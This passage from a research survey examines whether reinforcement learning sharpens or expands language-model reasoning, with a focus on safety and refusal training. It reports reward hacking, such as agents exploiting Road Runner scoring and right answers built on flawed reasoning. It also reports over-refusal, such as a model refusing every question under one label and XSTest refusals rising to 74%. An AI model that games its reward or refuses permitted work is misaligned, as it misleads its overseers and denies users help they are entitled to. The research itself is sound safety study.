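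They also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable features. The features that RL strengthened most responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and mathematical markup. Adding those features to the starting model's activity roughly reproduced the RL model's scores without further training. A warm start already teaches format, so this kind of gain should be smaller in a warm-started safety run.

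Longer training brought a larger change. When Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They describe this as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning, but sharpening can also raise single-attempt accuracy. To show that the model could solve problems the starting model could not, they would need to compare the two at large k.

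### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, especially when the answer is a short integer and the model has a thousand attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes CoT-pass@k, which counts a sample only if both its chain of thought and its answer are correct. The formula is the same as for pass@k, except that c is the number of samples that pass both checks. If only one of the two correct answers in the earlier example had sound reasoning, CoT-pass@3 would be 1 − 84/120, or 0.30, while pass@3 would still be 0.53.

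They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with a variant of GRPO. The starting model caught up as usual on ordinary pass@k, but the RL model stayed ahead on CoT-pass@k for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems came out after the starting model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and another competition set, where the starting model also soon found sound solutions. RL brought no improvement on Minerva.

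This result depends on the grader. Wen and colleagues used an 8B reasoning model to check each solution several times and confirmed some of its verdicts by hand. Repeated checks reduce random errors, but they would not remove a consistent bias toward solutions written in the style of a reasoning model.

Yue and colleagues had also worried about lucky guesses, so they read solutions themselves. Of 25 GSM8K problems that their starting model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one valid solution. Five of six similarly hard AIME problems did too, after the researchers set aside one ambiguous case. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the whole crossover, at least for that 7B model. But six problems are too few to settle how much lucky guesses matter on the hardest questions, where Wen and colleagues found the largest effect.

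Wen and colleagues also work out how strongly a reward for answers alone favours sound reasoning. Let p be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives a correct answer, and β the same chance for unsound reasoning. In a large group whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the average advantage of a sound rollout is

(1 − p) × (α − β) / σ

This is positive whenever α is greater than β. If p is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, a sound rollout has an average advantage of about +0.97 and an unsound one about −0.24.

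The gap between α and β is probably much smaller for refusal, where careless and careful traces often receive the same reward. If α is 1 and β is 0.98, with p still at 0.2, the average advantage of sound reasoning falls to about 0.13. About 88% of groups of eight would contain only safe answers and so provide no reward signal.

Wen and colleagues saw a similar problem when they repeated the RL training. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still came from flawed reasoning. A safety run could likewise end with a nearly perfect reward and poor reasoning behind many of the refusals.

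### Training for longer

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the runs they examined were too short. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL suggests that earlier studies may have trained on only one kind of problem and stopped before real exploration could begin. ProRL trained a 1.5B model for much longer, on a wider range of tasks, and reported new reasoning patterns. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, so supervised training came before reinforcement learning, as in a typical safety pipeline.

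Wu and colleagues compared ProRL's second version with its starting model. They drew thousands of samples per math problem and up to 16,384 for some puzzles, then sorted the questions by which model solved them at least once.

| | Both models | Only after RL | Only before RL | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| Other tasks | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |

RL gained 48 questions and lost 175. Some of these changes are bound to be due to chance, since a model that solves a question once in 10,000 attempts on average has about a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 8,192. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it is unlikely to explain the imbalance.

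Results varied a lot between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version of ProRL got 96% right with one attempt, against 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. This is a very useful form of sharpening. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% and the starting model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other puzzle tasks, ProRL stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts tested, which is evidence of expansion.

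Prolonged RL can therefore enable a model to solve new problems, although this model lost more problems than it gained. The gains were also more common outside mathematics, where new problems made up 3.6% of the second version's successes, compared with 0.7% in mathematics.

### The edge of competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They pretrained small models from scratch on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. They then ran GRPO separately on problems from four ranges of difficulty and tested the models on problems with up to 20 operations. A solution counted only if every step and the final answer were right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

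On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever problems it trained on. On longer problems, RL could also raise pass@128, by up to 42%. The most reliable gains came from training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, which the starting model solved occasionally. Zhang and colleagues call this the "edge of competence". Easier problems left the model little to learn, and it seldom solved the hardest ones, so RL had few successes to reinforce.

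They suggest that researchers who found no expansion had mostly tested mathematics and coding, which pretraining already covers well, while those who found expansion had used tasks that pretraining barely covered. ProRL's gains outside mathematics fit this account.

In another experiment, they varied how often pretraining included simple problems set in an unfamiliar context. RL failed to carry the model's skills over to that context when these problems made up 0.1% of the data or less, but 1% was enough for it to succeed, even on problems with 20 operations.

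These results show expansion more clearly than those from ordinary models, but they don't necessarily show discovery, because a model can solve a 14-step problem by linking together more of the operations it already knows. For refusal, openly harmful requests are probably well within a warm-started model's ability. Disguised or ambiguous requests are more likely to be at the edge of that ability, so they are the more promising place to look for expansion.

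*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* tackles problems beyond that edge. The method has three steps, which the researchers repeated three times for each of five models:

1. Sample each training problem up to 256 times to find out how hard it is for the current model.
2. Fine-tune the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 to 43 problems that it rarely or never solves.
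3. Run GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, in 538 cases the starting model failed to solve a test problem in 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these, but could no longer solve 38 that they had solved before.

Some of the starting scores look suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved only 23% of AIME 2024 and 12% of AIME 2025 within 256 attempts. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, a Qwen3 base model half that size solved 64% of the same two sets, also within 256 attempts. A length limit or a formatting problem may have hidden solutions that the larger model could already produce, and a few teacher examples could fix that without teaching it any mathematics. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had more normal starting scores and still gained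 seven of the 60 AIME problems, so formatting may not explain all of the gains.

The study also did not test the teacher's examples without the RL that followed, so it can't separate their effects. Even if all the gains are real, any new method may have come from the teacher. That would expand what the model can do, but it would not be discovery by RL. The results do suggest that a few well-chosen demonstrations can let RL learn from problems where it would otherwise get no signal.

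### How few decisions carry the gain

If RL mainly makes a model more confident in its existing preferences, the same gain should be possible without training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tests this on Qwen3-4B-Base and a version trained with GRPO, with no supervised stage. Power sampling, which makes a model's likely responses even likelier, recovered about 18% of the gain from RL on MATH-500. On the harder AIME problems, it did not consistently beat choosing the most likely token at each step. RL favours responses that earn reward, which are not always the starting model's most likely responses.

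The researchers then combined the two models. At each step, they compared the models' most likely next tokens. If the tokens matched, they sampled from the starting model as usual. If the tokens differed, they used the RL model's. These substitutions occurred at only about 4% of positions, but they raised pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, about 90% of the gain achieved by the RL model itself, which scored 19.3%.

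The RL model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the starting model to begin the same way raised its score to 13.2%, recovering 35% of the RL model's gain. Copying other habits did not work. The RL model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting "Wait" at fixed points in the starting model's responses cut accuracy to 4.5%. Most of the RL model's replacements in successful responses were ordinary changes of wording, and their effect seems to depend on where they occur.

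With 256 attempts, the starting model solved 61.6% of problems, the RL model 61.4%, and the combined system 67.5%. The combined system's lead over the RL model is statistically significant, but its lead over the starting model could be due to chance. The RL model's choices may therefore be more useful than its pass@256 suggests, because RL also made its responses less varied. The researchers caution that this does not show RL created reasoning unavailable to the starting model.

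Refusal reasoning might also depend on a few early choices, such as whether the trace begins with a discussion of what the user wants. Developers could test this by making the same substitutions in a model before and after safety RL.

### A solved problem is not a strategy

Pass@k can reveal expansion but cannot establish discovery, and for refusal even expansion is hard to show. If a starting policy declines the question about stealing wallets 75% of the time, its pass@4 is already 99.6%, so RL can barely raise that number however much it changes the reasoning. The pass@k formula would be more useful if c counted the responses that use a particular strategy, such as working out what the user intends, although grading them would be much harder than checking an integer answer.

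## Experiments that vary the demonstrations given before reinforcement learning

Repeated sampling shows what RL changed in one model, but not what RL would have done if that model had learned from other demonstrations, or from none. To find that out, researchers have to change the demonstrations and run RL again. They did this with game-playing programs and robots years before they did it with language models.

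### Games and robot hands

AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict moves from 30 million moves by human experts and then improved by playing against itself, as Hester, Vecerik and colleagues explain in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017). Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), started with only the rules. After three days of training it beat the original AlphaGo 100 to 0 and had found new moves, Axios reported in *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). This shows that a program could reach superhuman play without human games, but the score doesn't isolate their effect because the two programs also had different networks and search methods.

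Hester and colleagues measured the benefit of demonstrations more directly. A person played each of 42 Atari games between three and twelve times. Their agent learned first from these recordings, then by playing while still training on the recordings. Over the first million steps it outscored an agent without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games, and the other agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. Imitation alone scored below the demonstrator in every game. With RL added, the agent beat the best human demonstration in 14 games, so the demonstrations sped up early learning without limiting the agent to the demonstrator's scores.

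One of those 14 games was Road Runner, where RL agents usually exploit the scoring in a way that looks nothing like human play. The agent with demonstrations scored higher than the one without for 36 million steps, and then their scores were level. The agent with demonstrations may have found the same exploit, although no demonstration contained it.

On some tasks, RL makes no progress without demonstrations. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, trained a simulated robot hand to move a ball, turn a pen, open a door and hammer in a nail. With a reward only for finishing the task, RL from scratch never succeeded at three of the four tasks, so it had nothing to reinforce. Imitating 25 demonstrations per task usually failed too. After imitation alone, the hand could often pick up the hammer but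 seldom swung it near the nail. Imitation followed by RL reached a 90% success rate on every task, after the equivalent of three to six hours of robot time.

RL could also learn the tasks without demonstrations if the researchers designed rewards for the intermediate steps, but it then took 16 to 98 hours. It found strategies that nobody had demonstrated, but the movements were erratic, and in the ball task they failed when the ball's size or weight changed. The hands that had started from demonstrations moved more like people's hands and coped better with such changes.

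Safety training for language models lacks much of what made reinforcement learning's successes in games possible. A game has an exact score, so an odd move that wins is a good move, but an odd refusal may score well only because the grader is flawed. AlphaGo Zero trained against itself, so its opponent improved as it did, while a fixed set of harmful prompts gets easier as training continues. Games also take little compute to simulate, and Hester and colleagues trained for up to 200 million steps per game, whereas each safety rollout requires generating a full response and grading it.

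### Skipping the supervised stage

The nearest equivalent of the AlphaGo comparison for language models comes from Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint they tried several recipes:

- **Direct RL:** GRPO with no supervised stage.
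- **SFT:** supervised training on one worked solution per problem.
- **SFT then RL:** the usual pipeline, with both stages using the same problems.
- **SFT-Gold:** supervised training on every available solution, about 23 per problem, with or without RL afterwards.

The RL runs used 32 rollouts per prompt and rewarded the final answer, with a small reward for correct formatting. Bansal and colleagues trained every run until it stopped improving, so the differences can't be due to stopping RL too early.

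On GSM8K, RL applied directly to the pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. In the usual pipeline, SFT raised both scores, with a large gain in pass@32, and RL then raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. The same RL algorithm therefore looked like expansion when it started from the pretrained model and like sharpening when it started from the fine-tuned one.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the supervised stage causes the sharpening. They hypothesize that a model that has already seen solutions to the training problems can only refine them, while a model that hasn't seen them has to find its own. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by using different problems for the two stages. If the hypothesis is right, RL on problems that the supervised stage left out should still raise pass@32.

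A simpler reading is that direct RL had more room to raise pass@32 because it started lower. From about 10 billion pretraining tokens onwards, it ended with about the same pass@32 as SFT alone or SFT followed by RL, so the recipes differed mainly in which stage produced the gain. If the same is true of refusal, safety RL after a thorough warm-start could look like pure sharpening even if RL alone would have produced much of the same behaviour.

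Leaving out the supervised stage is a crude form of the removal test for discovery, but these results don't meet its full requirements. Thirty-two attempts is a small number, and the gain might vanish at larger k. Bansal and colleagues write that direct RL discovers new reasoning paths, but their evidence is the rise in pass@32, which doesn't show whether the solutions use new methods.

Direct RL worked early in pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, it raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. But these early runs were unreliable, and the early scores are the best of four random seeds, according to the companion blog post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026). In one failed run, the training reward rose almost exactly as it did in a successful run, but the reward on held-out problems reached only 10%, all of it from the credit for format, and pass@32 on GSM8K got worse.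 The problem disappeared by 10 billion tokens. A safety team that watches only the training reward could miss such a failure, especially when the model starts with little relevant ability.

#### More solutions per problem

With SFT-Gold, which has about 23 solutions per problem, supervised training alone beat both direct RL and supervised training followed by RL at pass@8 and pass@32. Adding RL still gave the best pass@1. The varied demonstrations therefore gave the model coverage that it did not gain by exploring on its own, and RL then reduced some of that coverage while improving reliability.

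It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from variety, because SFT-Gold also had about 23 times as many examples, and no run used that many examples with only one solution per problem. The result is still relevant to refusal, since a safety dataset with one approved response per prompt is closer to the single-solution condition. If refusal behaves like mathematics, training on several different good traces for the same prompt should give RL more varied reasoning to reinforce.

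#### Harder problems

Direct RL did less well on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. According to the companion post, it improved pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 by 5% to 10% over the pretrained checkpoints but remained below both SFT and the usual pipeline. Bansal and colleagues then tried a model with 4 billion parameters, which started from higher scores but gained no more from RL than the small model. When they instead added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the small model's pretraining, direct RL matched SFT.

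The additional data included over a billion tokens of worked solutions to MATH-style problems. Direct RL had caught up partly because the model had already seen demonstrations in this data, though they weren't called demonstrations. Any claim that a safety run used no demonstrations should be treated with similar caution, because pretraining text contains many examples of people declining requests and explaining why.

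More sampling didn't make up for a weak starting model either. In a separate experiment with GSM8K-style problems, 64 rollouts per prompt led to about the same final scores as 5, even on problems that the starting model solved in at most 8 of 64 attempts. With 64 rollouts, the model learned more from each problem, but training used more computing power to reach the same scores.

#### Using demonstrations during RL

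Bansal and colleagues also combined the two stages by averaging an RL update and an SFT update at each training step. Among recipes with one solution per problem, this gave the best pass@32 at every checkpoint, although pass@1 was lower than with direct RL or SFT. It also avoided the average drop of 4 to 8 percentage points that SFT caused on six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics.

The earlier work on games and robots also kept using its demonstrations during RL. Hester and colleagues found that loading them only at the start gave worse results. Rajeswaran and colleagues added a demonstration term to every RL update and gradually reduced its weight, because a demonstration of hitting the nail helps little until the robot hand can hold the hammer. The later steps of a refusal trace might likewise be easier to learn once the model reliably gets the earlier ones right, but a warm-start that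 ends before RL begins provides no demonstrations at that stage.

### Which demonstrated behaviour survives

When demonstrations show several ways of doing a task, RL tends to converge on one. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) could observe this because they pretrained their models from scratch on worked solutions in recognisable formats. The TinyGSM dataset has solutions in simple code, OpenMathInstruct1 uses a different style of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. RL on GSM8K problems followed pretraining, with no supervised stage between them.

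In a model with 150 million parameters, nearly all responses had switched to the TinyGSM format by the end of the first pass through the RL problems. The largest gain in accuracy came at the same time. Pass@64 fell towards the end of training. With a KL penalty ten times stronger, some answers stayed in ordinary language and pass@64 remained stable, while pass@1 was about the same.

The format that won was usually the most accurate one at the start, but not always:

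| Model and pretraining data | Format after RL | Most common before RL? | Most accurate before RL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M, TinyGSM and 4 copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | No, 28% against 62% | Yes |
| 150M, TinyGSM and 8 copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 | Yes | No |
| 1B, all three datasets | Ordinary language | No, it was the least common | No |

In the second case, RL made the model worse overall because the model abandoned the better format. The third case is harder to explain. A format that starts behind could win if the model improves at it faster, whereas the mixture model from the theory section assumes that each format's accuracy is fixed, so the most accurate one wins in the long run. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was more capable of answering correctly in ordinary language, while the smaller one relied on simple code.

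For refusal, how often each style appears in a warm-start dataset may therefore not predict which one RL will keep. A larger model might settle on a different style from a smaller one trained on the same data, so the result of a pilot run on a small model may not hold for a larger one.

RL also made the model's use of its dominant format more consistent. Zhao and colleagues pretrained one small model on TinyGSM alone, and after RL it followed the dataset's conventions more closely, down to the type of quotation mark. Some of the improvement went beyond style, since RL on GSM8K also raised accuracy on harder problems from MATH. The gain was larger when pretraining had included MATH-style solutions. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three datasets improved from 33.4% to 43.8%, while a model pretrained without MATH-style solutions rose only from 4.8% to 9.6%.

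A preference for one arithmetic format is mostly harmless, but Barzdukas and colleagues built a case in which the surviving behaviour came with an unwanted one. They labelled each of 375 multiple-choice science questions either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" at the start. Then they wrote transcripts for two personas. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Each persona gives its name first, so it is clear which one is responding.

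After SFT on 1,500 of these transcripts, Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, responded as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise. The researchers then ran RL only on questions with label A, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name the model used. After this, the model responded as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but its accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0 because it refused every question with that label. The questions under the two labels were identical, so the model had not lost the knowledge it needed. RL only under label B had the opposite effect.

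The improvement under label A also came from ability the model already had. Before any of this training, it had scored 65.1% on the same test. SFT taught it to refuse half the time, and RL removed the refusals where they lowered reward. The starting score of 0.40 is slightly higher than an even mixture of the personas would give, apparently because the test always took the most likely token, which magnifies small imbalances between them. In preliminary runs with random sampling, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60, in line with the share of responses from Alice.

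The same pattern appeared with other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and with two different sets of questions in place of the labels. It also appeared when the personas had no names and differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese. This last version is the closest to refusal reasoning, because the reasoning style determined how the model behaved on questions not used in RL.

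Barzdukas and colleagues designed their demonstrations to produce this result, and ordinary safety data won't divide so neatly into personas. But a milder version could occur if one group of annotators writes careful refusals of dangerous requests and also declines most medical questions, while a second group is helpful about medicine but careless about danger. If RL then uses only dangerous prompts, it will favour the first group's style, and the model may start declining medical questions too, even though no RL prompt taught it to.

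### Rare moves in chess

If RL only chose among a model's common behaviours, good but rare ones would stay rare. This is easier to check in chess than in mathematics, because a program can list every legal move and identify the best one. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games written as lists of moves, then used SFT to teach them to reason before moving.

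To make each demonstration, they sampled likely continuations of the game from a pretrained model, arranged them as a tree and wrote it out branch by branch, ending with the best line. The reasoning traces therefore came from a model's own predictions about chess, and the supervised stage mainly taught the models to lay out several options and choose one. They then trained the models with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right.

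Shen and colleagues estimated the probability of each move from 128 sampled traces per puzzle, before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. It also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already preferred, while the correct move stayed out of the top three.

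In one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model put about 95% of its probability on a single wrong move. SFT spread the probability over many moves, but the correct one remained unlikely. Over 750 steps of RL, the correct move became the model's first choice, although another wrong move kept a large share of the probability.

Shen and colleagues call the promotion of these unlikely moves "tail discovery", but 5% is a high cutoff for calling a move unlikely. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, so picking one at random would give the correct move a probability of around 3%. A move with a probability of 4% would turn up in more than a quarter of groups of eight rollouts. Sampling could therefore readily find many of these moves, and their promotion may be sharpening in this report's terms.

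However, RL changed how the model ranked the moves, in ways that depended on the puzzle. Uniform sharpening would have made the model more confident in its existing preferences, which is equivalent to raising every starting probability to the same power and rescaling. The best fit of this kind closed only 17% of the gap between the model before RL and the model after it.

These changes hardly showed in pass@16, which stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. Shen and colleagues attribute this to RL bringing out some rare correct moves but strengthening wrong ones elsewhere. A flat score at large k can therefore hide substantial changes in both directions. Studies of refusal may need to follow the same puzzle-by-puzzle approach and record which way of reasoning becomes more common on each prompt.

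The traces also show that after RL the models considered more alternatives and chose better among them, but they didn't look further ahead and still struggled with lines of more than five moves. The demonstrations finished each branch before starting the next, whereas after RL the models returned more often to lines they had already considered. This may be a new strategy, but the study doesn't show whether it helped or whether the models did it just as well before RL.

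### Difficulty, diversity and length of training

These experiments appear to disagree. RL after SFT only sharpened Bansal and colleagues' model, but in chess it made rare correct moves more common. Direct RL raised pass@32 in one GSM8K study but lowered pass@64 in another.

Much of the first disagreement comes from averaging over problems of different difficulty. Bansal and colleagues report one score for all of GSM8K, and the chess models' overall score was just as flat. Shen and colleagues saw the rare moves only when they separated the puzzles by difficulty and looked at individual moves. Reinforcement learning could also have promoted rare solutions on the harder GSM8K problems, with losses elsewhere outweighing the gains.

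Difficulty also depends on the starting policy. SFT can make a hard problem too easy for RL to add much, while many MATH problems may have stayed beyond the "edge of competence" that Zhang and colleagues describe. In chess, pretraining loss predicted performance after RL on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99.

The diversity of the demonstrations may better explain the second disagreement. Zhao and colleagues' models had learned to solve the same kind of problem in several formats, and a model may solve a problem in one format that it fails to solve in another. RL discarded all but one format, which would lower pass@64 even as the model became better at the format it kept. Bansal and colleagues' single-solution SFT and SFT-Gold runs are consistent with this, since the model with more varied solutions had more coverage to lose. The pretraining mixtures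 differed in many other respects, though, so this explanation remains untested.

The content of the demonstrations can matter as much as their number. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned their chess models on answers alone, pass@1 improved at every model size. For the larger models, however, training on traces that laid out several options gave a higher pass@16, especially on hard puzzles. Training on refusal traces that cover two or three readings of a request before choosing one might preserve more alternatives than training on traces that go straight to a verdict.

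Longer training has two opposing effects. The correct move in the hard chess puzzle took hundreds of steps to become the model's top-ranked move, so a short run would have missed it. But the model also grew more confident over the same period, and Zhao and colleagues saw pass@64 fall only late in training, long after one format had become dominant. Two studies of the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they stopped training at different points. Bansal and colleagues' final scores avoid the problem of stopping too early, but they would not show whether coverage rose and then fell.

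In chess, a rare correct move can earn a reward that the usual wrong move can't, but a careful refusal often earns no more than a curt one. RL is therefore more likely to make rare refusal strategies common on ambiguous requests, but the chess results suggest that it may also strengthen a wrong initial judgment on those same requests.

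## Whether refusal reasoning is already present before safety training

In the chess experiments, RL could make rare correct moves common because the starting policy occasionally played them. Whether RL could do the same for careful refusals depends on what a model can already do when safety training begins. Most of the evidence on this comes from instructing models to refuse or from reading their internal activity, because the sampling method used in mathematics works poorly for refusals.

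### The best and worst of many samples

Pass@k is high even for an unsafe model because refusals are easy to sample. A model that refuses a harmful request in only 5% of attempts and complies in the rest has a pass@64 of 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. Its curve at large k would therefore look like evidence of sharpening, regardless of what RL did to the reasoning.

Safety also depends on a model's worst response, because a user can keep asking until the model complies. If each response is safe 99% of the time, the chance that 64 responses are all safe is 0.99^64, or about 53%. This worst-of-k score can be estimated in much the same way as pass@k. If c of n samples are safe, the chance that k of them chosen at random are all safe is C(c, k) / C(n, k). *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) expresses the same risk as the number of responses it takes to get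 an unsafe one, which averages 100 when each response is safe 99% of the time.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports sampling five safety-trained chat models 10,000 times on each of 313 harmful questions, without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. Over 10,000 samples per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. The figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%. Some of these answers may be grading errors, since a grader that wrongly flags an average of one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of the questions even if every answer were safe.

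Much smaller samples can also mislead. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compares the verdict from a single Llama 3.1 8B response with the verdict from five. The two agree 98.7% of the time when the model always picks its most likely token, but only 90.3% at a sampling temperature of 1. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of AI agents on long tasks, repeated runs exposed more safety failures in every model.

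Sharpening can make a mathematics model lose rare successes. In safety, the rare responses that matter most are failures, so sharpening towards refusal improves worst-of-k, the score of the worst of k sampled responses. Worst-of-k is therefore a poor test of whether reinforcement learning discovered new refusal reasoning, although it is a good measure of safety.

### Measures that would fit refusal

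A model that refuses everything has a perfect worst-of-k score. A fairer measure would count a success only when the model declines a harmful request and answers a similar harmless one, such as a question about protecting a wallet from thieves.

Zhang (2026), in *C-Instrument*, used matched pairs to test a guard model, which reasons about a prompt and then labels it safe or unsafe. RL after supervised training raised the model's consistency on these pairs from 0.69 to 0.81, but the share of harmful prompts it missed in a separate, disguised set rose from 26.7% to 32.8%. Zhang concludes that RL moved the model along the trade-off between refusing too much and too little without improving both. The matched pairs were mostly short and simple, so a good test of refusal would also need disguised requests.

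Scoring pairs by their best result would bring back the original problem. A model that refuses at random half the time handles a pair correctly in a quarter of attempts, so it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. Researchers should therefore report the average or the worst result over many attempts.

Measuring the coverage of strategies requires another count. Graders would first label each trace with the strategies it contains. If c(s) of n samples use strategy s and end in an acceptable answer, the expected number of different strategies among k samples is

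sum over s of [1 − C(n − c(s), k) / C(n, k)]

Suppose 100 samples from a starting policy all decline a request. Eighty are curt, 15 work out the user's intent and 5 offer a safe alternative. Eight of these samples, drawn at random, would contain an average of 2.1 different strategies. If 100 samples taken after RL consist of 98 curt refusals and 2 that work out intent, the average falls to 1.2, even though the refusal rate is 100% both times.

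Graders would also have to judge the reasoning, as Wen and colleagues did for mathematics with CoT-pass@k. A refusal would count only if its trace gave a sound reason for declining, but reasonable graders may disagree about what a user probably wants.

No published study appears to have measured the coverage of refusals at large k before and after safety RL, let alone the coverage of refusal strategies. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), which tracks which mathematics problems a model becomes able or unable to solve, recommends adding subject-specific checks and human review before using its method on open-ended tasks.

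The closest safety study, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026), trained a model with 4 billion parameters to question a simulated patient and then choose an action. It counted a case as covered if at least one of 12 sampled dialogues scored about as well as the best possible strategy. On medication refills, the model covered all seven high-risk test cases both after its warm-start and after GRPO. But after GRPO its average reward on those cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032, and the average number of questions it asked across all cases fell from 2.8 to 1.3. Each question slightly reduced the reward, so RL had taught the model to skip questions that it sometimes needed. This was a single run with very few high-risk cases, but it illustrates how coverage can stay perfect while the model's procedure gets worse.

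### Refusals that an instruction brings out

A model that often complies with harmful requests may still refuse them reliably when told to. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, used this to create training data in four steps:

1. Put an instruction before each harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt."
2. Let the model write its own reasoning and answer.
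3. Discard responses that a separate classifier judges unsafe.
4. Remove the instruction and fine-tune the model on the remaining responses, together with its ordinary responses to harmless prompts.

The classifier discarded only 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's responses to harmful prompts. The highest rate was 12.86%, for the smallest model tested from DeepSeek's distilled series, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. Without the instruction, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 35% of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and the DeepSeek model did so for 67%. Fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 9%, and the model declined only 1.2% of the prompts in XSTest that look dangerous but are safe.

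Qwen3-8B could therefore already write refusals that passed the filter when given a twelve-word instruction, and fine-tuning taught it to do so without the instruction. If RL had produced the same change, that would not have shown that RL taught the model to reason about harm.

Lee and colleagues also ran GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B, using a safety classifier for the reward. Their safety score averages three harmful-response rates and one over-refusal rate, so lower is better. GRPO reduced it from 48.2% to 37.0%. When the model was instead instructed to write refusals and then fine-tuned on them, the score fell to 29.7% in about a seventh of the time. RL therefore did not outperform fine-tuning on refusals the model could already write on request, although this was one RL set-up on a very small model.

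The researchers also tried generating the data without the instruction. They sampled five responses per prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. Training Qwen3-8B on this data made its safety score slightly worse, moving it from 19.6% to 21.3% (lower is better). But a prompt the model answers safely half the time has only about a 3% chance of passing this filter. The training data therefore mostly covered prompts the model already handled well, so the result does not show that uninstructed refusals were too rare to learn from.

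A bigger problem with interpreting the instructed refusals is that the instruction already specifies the verdict. The model only has to justify refusing, which is easier than working out whether a request is harmful. Lee and colleagues tried two other instructions on Qwen3-0.6B, one to evaluate the risks and refuse, the other to examine the harmful intent and refuse. Training on the resulting data led to noticeably more harmful responses than training on data from the plain instruction. A small model may therefore be able to refuse when told to, but not to use the more careful strategies well.

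The reasoning in the refusals still mattered for some models. When Lee and colleagues removed it from the training data, the 7B distilled model's safety score worsened from 29.5% to 44.4% (lower is better), while Qwen3-0.6B's improved slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%. Lee and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason about harmless prompts but not harmful ones may disrupt its reasoning in general, so the worse scores may not reflect the value of safety reasoning itself.

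López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, applied a similar method to political manipulation, which Qwen3-8B originally refused only 9.5% of the time. Refusals were easy to elicit with instructions. One attempt per prompt left 19.9% of about 40,000 prompts without an acceptable refusal, and further attempts with increasingly forceful instructions reduced this to 0.2%. Training on this more complete set raised refusals of political manipulation to 84.8% and cut unsafe responses on three broader benchmarks from 26.3% to 0.1%. But it also raised refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 2% to 74%.

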